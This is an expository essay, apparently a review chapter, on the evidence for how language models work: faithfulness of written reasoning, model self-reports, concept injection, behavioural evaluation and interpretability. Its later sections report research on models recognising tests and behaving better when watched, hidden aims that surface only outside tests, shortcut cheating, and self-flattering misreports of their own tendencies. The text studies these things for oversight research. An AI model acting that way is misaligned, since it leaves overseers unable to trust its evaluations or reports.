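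Much of the advantage of written reasoning came from information about the passage. In one case, a model wrote that the text mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so it could not give a founding date for the eastern one. Any careful reader could have noticed this. The Llama 3 model's reasoning raised the rate of exact predictions by 24 points for its own answers, but also by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers.

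Such reasoning seems to be faithful in some cases and not in others. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64 and found features for the intermediate step it had written down. When the problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model's response reported a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. All three responses could look like ordinary working to a user.

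Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint, for example adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when the hint is there, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become less informative as models improve, because the mistakes they detect become rare. They quote Anthropic's September 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company had no viable evaluations dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

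Success with planted hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. In their own research on models that reason before answering, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even for someone who could read the reasoning.

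### Asking models what they would do

A user may also want to know how a model generally behaves, for example how often it gives up a correct answer when someone disagrees. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can answer such questions about themselves. Its nine evaluations covered general ability, bias towards demographic groups, giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks, misusing tools, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent.

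The twelve entries came from six companies or laboratories. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under various conditions. In the test of pushback, the conditions were academic subjects, and a model might, for example, abandon its correct answers more often in law than in physics. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 that they were unrelated.

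A model could do well on this test just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave, so the researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and made several other comparisons. The table gives the average correlations.

| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general |
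| The model's measured behaviour under other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 when another model, Claude Sonnet 4, made the prediction from the same record |
| The exact questions in the evaluation | +0.24 | +0.28 when the question was about AI agents in general |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact questions helped (+0.24), but the models' answers about AI agents in general then predicted their behaviour just as well (+0.28, a difference too small to show that the general question works better). The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (+0.35). The average of the other models' measured behaviour, which doesn't require asking any model for a prediction, reached +0.53.

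Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of every model in the study. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the other models. If a model had been describing something particular to itself, its predictions should have matched its own behaviour much better than the others' behaviour.

This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular for a model to know. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

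model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that random error in the measurements allows. The share was only about 4% for general ability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. The model saw only the beginning of the long interactions in those tests, so its failure to predict them may have little to do with self-knowledge. The test of demographic bias is better evidence about self-knowledge, because it involves no long interaction and the models differed a great deal on it. Yet the models' predictions about themselves scored +0.26, the same as their predictions about AI agents in general.

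Some signs of self-knowledge remain. After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation (+0.12) with a model's own behaviour. This could reflect the model's knowledge of itself, or a way of reading the questions that this particular group of models did not share.

### A favourable bias

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. When high rates were harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On general ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat more caution than the main findings, which came from analyses they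 had specified in advance.

The bias was strongest in the test of tool misuse. When models saw the exact questions and predicted their own behaviour, they almost always denied that they would do anything wrong, and their predictions scored +0.06. Their predictions scored +0.43 when the same questions were about AI agents in general, so the models had relevant knowledge that they did not apply to themselves.

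The models might have deliberately misreported their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets respondents admit to something indirectly, but it revealed nothing more. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They also could not detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which might have made some models behave unusually well.

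The larger models' self-reports were not significantly better than the smaller models', though the data don't rule out a modest improvement. When the frontier models did predict better, they also did so when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned what AI assistants are like from text about them, and that training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If so, a user who asks a model whether it would lie under pressure mostly gets its description of AI assistants in general, adjusted in its own favour.

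### Training models to predict themselves

Developers could try to train self-knowledge into a model. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it. For example, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to explain some code containing the function

randomNum(max, min) = (random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

With 10 and 2 as inputs, this gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 attempts.

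The researchers used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the models' own behaviour. Two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, became much better at this, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when it read the same conversations.

This improvement doesn't show that the models were examining themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict properties of their own responses and interpreted the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The usual test for this is to train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the second model can. Karvonen and colleagues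 ran this test in both directions with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the outsider did as well each time. Other researchers have reported an advantage for the first model on questions with planted hints, so the answer may depend on what the model has to predict.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, a problem that does not arise when we learn about someone else. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour changed along with the predictions, so the models had partly learned to describe what they used to be like. Their predictions improved mainly on the kinds of question they had practised, and the improvement did not spread widely to other behaviours.

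### Detecting an injected concept

A researcher who adds a known concept to a model's activations can check whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Claude models can introspect this way. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. He then added a multiple of the result to the activations while the model answered a different question, as other researchers do with persona vectors.

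Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The first is that the model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The second is that the description must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because training taught it to is accurate, but it may not have examined anything. The third is that the state must influence the description internally, rather than through the model's earlier output. If a model infers that it is thinking about the sea because it has mentioned the sea in every sentence, it has only read its own output.

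The last condition is that the model must represent the fact that it is in this state. Suppose researchers stimulate the word "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. To make this less likely, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it used the injected word, and then identified the concept correctly.

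Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement cannot explain the result. Its success rate was similar, at 18%, when Lindsey invited it to name any concept if it had detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model reported detecting a thought just to mention the word.

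Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model's reply denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With stronger injections, the concept often dominated the reply, or the text became garbled. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

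Even the successful replies include claims that nobody has checked. The model described injected thoughts as unnaturally prominent or as arriving from outside, and Lindsey warns that it may have invented these details. He also does not claim to have shown the fourth condition directly. A rather shallow mechanism might explain much of the result. For example, one part of the network might detect an unusual disturbance while another makes the injected word more likely. Some evidence suggests that these two steps are separate. When Lindsey injected random activations at greater strength, Opus 4.1 also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern.

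Lindsey also tested a more ordinary kind of self-report, a model's account of whether it meant what it said. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. But the second answer was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word both times.

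Statements such as "I don't know" can depend on internal states too. Anthropic found that features for being unable to answer are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, the model normally declined to answer, but it answered "chess" when researchers activated the features for a known answer. The mechanism can also fail without intervention, as when the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a familiar name, and gave a famous one that he did not write.

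Lindsey's results and those of Blandfort and Pawar are compatible. A concept that is active while a model writes a reply is present in the activations at that moment, so the model could in principle report it. But how often a model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations may not be represented in any one set of activations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is one reason training can teach a model a figure for its own behaviour without giving it a general ability to observe that behaviour.

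### Reporting contents and reporting causes

To explain how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to do more than report which concepts were active, because explaining a mechanism requires describing what depends on what. The model might correctly report that it was representing "near 92" and "ends in 5" and still be unable to explain how these led to 95.

Karvonen and colleagues ran into this difficulty with tools that read activations from outside. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changing a prompt would alter another model's behaviour, and gave it one of three tools for inspecting that model's activations. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made by reading the conversation alone. The output of one tool, which translates activations into ordinary language, nearly always included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused,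 but linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of those cases.

The activations may not contain this information in a readable form, or better tools may find it. Either way, a model that could perfectly describe the concepts active inside it might still be unable to explain its behaviour. Lindsey's experiment tests whether a model can describe those concepts, but users who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want an explanation of its behaviour.

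### Learning from a model that teaches

Developers could try to make a model teach people about itself and adapt its lessons to what each person already understands. A conversation has an advantage over a written explanation because a user can say what confuses her, ask for another example or offer her own theory, and the model can respond to her particular misunderstanding.

Her satisfaction with the lessons would be poor evidence that they were true, because convincing explanations are often imprecise and Hong and Roth's participants gained far more confidence than accuracy. Training the model on good explanations may not be enough either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain the causes of their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

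A better check would be to have learners predict the model's answers to new questions before and after the lessons. The model should answer these questions in fresh conversations, because otherwise its answers might conform to the theory it has just taught. A second group could take lessons about the model from a different model, and a third could learn about AI assistants in general. If all three groups improved equally, the lessons might still be useful, but the model would have contributed no special knowledge of itself.

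To test whether the lessons had taught anyone the mechanism, researchers would also have to ask students to predict what happens when something inside the network is changed. A student whom Claude had taught to carry the 1 could predict all of its correct sums, but she would have no reason to expect that altering a feature used in addition could change the date Claude gives for an article in *Polymer*.

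## What behavioural evaluation can and cannot establish

Suppose a user notices that a model often abandons a correct answer when she objects. Asking the model whether it does this would tell her little, but she can measure how often it happens. Behavioural evaluation, like conversation, uses only the model's input and output text. It yields better evidence than conversation because the researcher controls the input and counts the results.

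### From conversation to experiment

She would choose, say, 200 questions with known answers before seeing any results, so that she can't keep only the examples that suit her. She would ask each question several times in fresh conversations, because any one reply may be unusual. She would word the objection in several ways, since "Are you sure?" may have a different effect from "That's wrong." For comparison, she would need to give neutral replies, such as asking the model to repeat its answer. If the model changes 12% of its correct answers after an objection and 11% after a neutral reply, objecting makes little difference. She would also write down her prediction beforehand, so that she can't treat whatever happens as confirmation.

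She also needs a reliable way to score the replies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models a set of harmful requests, first unchanged and then with each of four framings, such as a statement that the situation was real. When a program searched the replies for keywords, the framing seemed to change how often the model complied in only 1 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. When a language model scored the same replies, the framing seemed to make a difference in 21. Random noise probably doesn't explain the higher number, because results for identical harmless prompts differed by only about 0.1 percentage points on average.

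### The case for a science of behaviour

In Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, calls both human minds and language models black boxes, which he says psychology is well equipped to investigate. In 2023 he proposed a "machine psychology" that treats the model as the subject of an experiment. Other researchers have since given models human tests of personality, moral values and obedience. These tests need care because Hagendorff and others find models more suggestible than people, and a small change in a question can greatly change the answer.

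In some ways a model is easier to experiment on than an animal. An animal remembers the last trial, but a researcher can return a model to exactly the same point in a conversation, change one word and compare the results. Long, unplanned conversations are also useful, as fieldwork is. Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees using tools because she spent years near them, when few scientists would have thought to test for tool use. A fluent user may likewise be the first to notice something that researchers then test.

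Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend this kind of research against colleagues who dismiss it as tinkering. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that works on a particular task, from prompt science, which uses inputs to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs. Prompt science has to make claims that could turn out false, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" makes models more accurate on mathematics problems. Researchers also found by prompting that models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the input, and that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we met intelligent aliens, we would learn things by playing cards with them that we could hardly learn by dissecting them.

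They also argue that changing a prompt is an intervention, just as changing an activation is, but at a different level of the system. In Marr's terms, they think prompting is most useful for showing what a model computes and why, while studying internals is most useful for showing how the parts carry it out. Both can provide evidence about the algorithm.

Critics object that a trivial change in a prompt's wording can change the result. Holtzman and Tan reply that this brittleness is a nuisance for engineers but useful to scientists, because every unexpected effect is a clue to what the model responds to. That is a good reply for researchers who deliberately vary the wording, but a result from a single wording may apply only to that wording.

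Another objection is that a researcher who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that scores well. Holtzman and Tan answer that if a better prompt gives better results, the model can do that well with that prompt. This is right if the prompt also succeeds on new questions, but the best score from fifty prompts is still not a fair estimate of what ordinary users will get.

### Abilities, rates and causes

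Behavioural evaluation can show that an ability exists, sometimes with very few trials. In 2023, GPT-4 decoded "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg" as "Well, if they don't come, so be it", which nobody would get by guessing. Failure is weaker evidence that an ability is missing, because the model might succeed with a different prompt. Models failed many mathematics problems that they could solve once researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning.

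Evaluation can also estimate how often something happens. If the model in the first example abandons 60 out of 200 correct answers, the observed rate is 30%, and its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

so the true rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. This range applies to questions like the ones on the list. If they were all about geography, the rate for medical questions could be quite different. Repeating each question ten times would not give the researcher 2,000 independent trials either, because replies to the same question tend to be alike.

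Because the researcher chooses the input, evaluation can also identify causes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some trials, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task. But the rest of the prompt stayed the same, so this is the kind of evidence that Woodward's criterion requires, in which setting one thing to a different value changes another.

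Such experiments can find causes that a model's own explanation leaves out. Sam Bowman and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. According to Scientific American, the models usually answered A to the next question as well, whether or not A was right, but almost never gave the pattern as their reason.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

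Researchers also have to decide which of the endless possible inputs to test. They get some ideas from talking with the model, and theoretical understanding, meaning knowledge of general principles from which they can derive its behaviour, can help them find inputs that few users would think of.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem a language model is trained to solve, and illustrates this approach with an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. A biologist could have predicted this difference from how the two birds feed. Pretraining trains a language model to estimate which text is probable, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct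 answer was probable text, even in tasks where its probability should not matter.

A shift cipher is a task of this kind. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so each message has exactly one correct decoding for a given shift. The reason for expecting probability to matter anyway comes from Bayes' rule:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

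Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible decoding. The first factor on the right should identify the correct decoding, because it is zero for every other one. But a network learns this factor only approximately, so several decodings remain possible, and the second factor then favours the more ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem the network has to solve, which is a description at Marr's computational level. They do not claim that the network performs the calculation.

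To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a less probable set, then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a still less probable one. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a high-probability sentence but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. In another test, it restored the word order of reversed sentences 97% of the time for probable sentences and 53% for improbable ones.

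They also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and it appears about 60 times as often in internet text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 was much better at the common shift. With a shift of 2, it decoded the sentence about people who don't come as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the task was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

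If a person decoded one such message, we would assume she knew the method and could apply it to any sentence, and a user would naturally assume the same of GPT-4. The user might find some errors after long use, but she would have little reason to look for them among improbable sentences, or to expect a wrong answer to read more naturally than the right one. Both ideas came from the theory, before the experiment.

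McCoy and colleagues had considered only training on next-word prediction. OpenAI had also trained its o1 model by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems, which made it a good further test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

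McCoy and colleagues count both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for their approach, since training on reasoning should help with such tasks and training on text should still affect performance. But an approach that can explain either result gets less support from each. Their prediction that o1 would do better on probable answers was riskier, because it could have done equally well on probable and improbable answers, or better on improbable ones. Their approach did not predict the size of the effect. Scores from 2023 and 2024 are also weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers.

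The same task can also measure a model's expectations more directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 try to decode random letters that contain no message. All 26 possible shifts fit the letters equally well, so a consistent preference for some shifts must come from the model.

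### When no failures appear

Suppose researchers run 3,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we can ask which *p* would make the result happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three. The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't show that. If people had a million similar conversations with the model every day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

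Even this limit depends on the trials being independent and resembling actual use. Three thousand trials made from thirty questions in a hundred wordings each are worth much less. Some failures may also occur only under a particular condition that the test hardly ever includes. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models with a condition of this kind that is rare in testing and common in use. If it occurs in a fraction *ε* of tests, the probability that *m* tests all miss it is

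(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

The paper proves that any estimate of the model's risk based only on outputs from such tests has a worst-case expected error at least proportional to this number. If the condition occurs in one test in 10,000, 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of missing it, and 30,000 tests still have a 5% chance.

This result applies to testers who draw their tests at random. Testers who suspect which condition triggers a failure can include it in every test, as McCoy and colleagues did with improbable sentences. Theory can therefore help testers find a failure in far fewer trials than random testing would take, but only if somebody has thought of that failure.

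### The same answers from different mechanisms

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Its builders have listed all the sensible conversations that fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The example also suggests that talking with a system may not show how it works, because nothing in the conversation would reveal the list.

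Nobody could build a machine that stores a list of replies to every possible conversation. Even with only ten sensible ways to continue at each of 100 steps, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with billions of weights cannot be storing such a list, so it must use some more compact method. This is a fair inference about the model's mechanism from its behaviour and its size.

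Block could accept all this, since his claim was about what behaviour proves in principle. For a real model, ruling out the complete list still leaves many compact methods that could produce the same behaviour. A table of all the sums of two numbers up to 999 has a million entries, which would fit easily on a phone, so both of the calculators described earlier could be built. Holtzman and Tan cite research in which small networks trained on modular addition also learned different methods, nicknamed the clock and the pizza.

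Behavioural evidence can help researchers distinguish between methods that would produce different errors. A machine that looks up sums in a table should fail when the numbers exceed the table's range, while one that carries digits should manage larger numbers but might slip on sums with many carries. Psychologists have learned a great deal about how people do arithmetic from evidence like this. However, researchers can only compare methods they have thought of. Someone testing whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used a table or carried the 1 might never have considered that it works out the rough total and the last digit separately.

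### Hidden aims

Developers also use behavioural tests to judge whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they intend in general and not only while they are testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows when such tests cannot settle this. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
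3. There are two possible sets of aims that would lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

If each output is equally likely under both sets of aims in every tested situation, then each possible set of test results is also equally likely under both. No result of those tests can therefore show which set of aims the model has.

Bayes' rule makes the consequence clearer. Let *A* be the hypothesis that a model has the intended aims everywhere, and *B* the hypothesis that it has different aims but acts on them only outside tests. After seeing the results, we should update our odds as follows:

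odds of *A* to *B* afterwards = odds before × *P*(results | *A*) / *P*(results | *B*)

The same tests can be strong evidence against one kind of bad model and no evidence against another. Suppose we begin by thinking *A* 20 times as likely as *B*. If a model of either kind would pass every test, the fraction equals 1, and the odds are still 20 to 1 after a thousand passes. A less careful model, *C*, would fail 1% of the tests, so the probability that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If we also began by thinking *A* 20 times as likely as *C*, 300 passes would raise those odds to about 400 to 1.

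Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One agent always steered away from the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. All the test layouts had guardrails, and in 100,000 test runs each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. In new layouts where guardrails were often missing, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the time.

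A tester who had thought to remove the guardrails would easily have found the difference, and that too would have been a behavioural test. The theorem is therefore about what a particular set of tests can show. Its conclusion is also close to its third assumption, because that assumption already supplies two sets of aims that the tests cannot tell apart. The practical question is how likely a real model is to resemble *B*.

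### Whether this is a special problem

All sciences draw general conclusions from limited data. Nobody takes seriously the theory that copper will stop conducting electricity next Tuesday, even though every measurement so far is compatible with it, because the theory is needlessly complicated and we know something about why metals conduct. A critic of Santos-Grueiro could argue that we should treat *B* the same way, because a model with one set of aims is simpler than one with two modes of behaviour, and its developers know what they trained it to do.

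This is a good objection to anyone who concludes from the theorem that we know nothing about a model's aims. In the calculation above, simplicity and knowledge of training count towards the odds before testing, and odds of 20 to 1 are still useful if the tests don't change them. But that confidence comes from assumptions about training, and passing more tests of the same kind does not increase it.

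Santos-Grueiro answers the point about simplicity with an experiment. He trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to give one label when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation and another when told that it was in use. After about 1,500 examples, it gave the correct label every time on new questions. Conditional behaviour is therefore simple enough for ordinary methods to teach. But he rewarded exactly this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to be helpful would produce it by accident.

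Despite its perfect score, the model had mostly learned to respond to particular phrases. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, it gave the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. This result partly supports the critic, since testers who varied their wording would soon have noticed something odd.

Unlike copper, a language model may also behave differently when it detects an experiment. Knowing how the model was trained may not rule this out. If developers train a model largely on exercises that look like tests, they reward good behaviour in those settings and know less about what the model has learned to do elsewhere. How much this matters depends on whether models can tell tests from ordinary use.

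### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, Holtzman and Tan wrote that language models are easier to study than people partly because they "do not suffer from observer effects". Later measurements of evaluation awareness make the quoted claim hard to defend.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of interactions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the record came from a test. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

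These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the records used. Across a set of real interactions, which model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference.

Some of models' apparent awareness of being tested is only sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues measured how well 37 open models could tell tests from real use. On ordinary records, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, below the human figure of 0.819. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. That model had been recognising multiple-choice questions and other typical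 features of tests.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. To look for an effect on behaviour, Anthropic has an investigator examine a model's internal states during simulated conversations and another model score the findings. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that in 43% of these conversations Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

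It is not obvious whether models behave better when told that they are being tested or when told that the situation is real. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, models complied with 18.0% of the harmful requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The models may have become more cautious because either statement drew attention to the consequences of a reply, rather than to please a grader.

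OpenAI found that six models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar situations in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared test results with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning contained references to being in an evaluation in 57 to 84% of test cases and 5 to 24% of real ones.

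The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the purpose correctly, but 22.8% of the time when they took it to be a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

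Companies now treat evaluation awareness as a practical problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

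Hsu and Arnesen found the gap between testing and use by comparing one set of outputs with another, without examining the models' internals. This is a useful check on a behavioural test, but it requires records of real use, which developers do not have when deciding whether to release a new model.

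## What interpretability research can and cannot establish

Developers have a new model's weights before release and can record every activation. Interpretability researchers try to learn from these numbers what they can't learn from the outputs alone. They can fairly easily show that the activations contain a piece of information. Showing that the model uses it is harder, and showing how the model gets from a question to an answer is harder still.

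### Probes

A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read one property of a text from a language model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers use one to look for truth. They give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer, and label each recording true or false. The probe never receives the sentences. In the simplest version, it learns a direction **w** and a number *b* from the labelled activations **a**, and computes

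probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **a** + *b*)))

If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain something that separates true sentences from false ones.

The best-known probes concern the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small network on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Although the network had never been shown a board, the researchers could use probes to identify from its activations which squares held which pieces. They needed a fairly complicated probe when they labelled pieces black or white, but a simple one worked when another team labelled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network.

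Researchers have found it harder to identify how models represent truth. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones, so it had detected something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences. Later studies of larger models found a direction in their activations that tracks truth more generally, and another whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is negated. Even a very accurate probe might be detecting what most experts believe rather than whether a statement is true, since both would produce nearly the same labels.

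A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. A barometer reading can help forecast a storm without causing it, and the information a probe finds can likewise help predict the model's output without affecting it.

### Sparse features

An MLP is made of thousands of simple units called neurons, and researchers once hoped to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to. Most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

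Sparse methods try to undo this by describing the activations as a sum of features:

**a** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction for one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is at the moment. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to the real activations, while a penalty keeps most of the *f*s at zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

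*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the output of a model's MLPs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. A person can read through 235 named features. However, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output had a normalised error of 21.7%.

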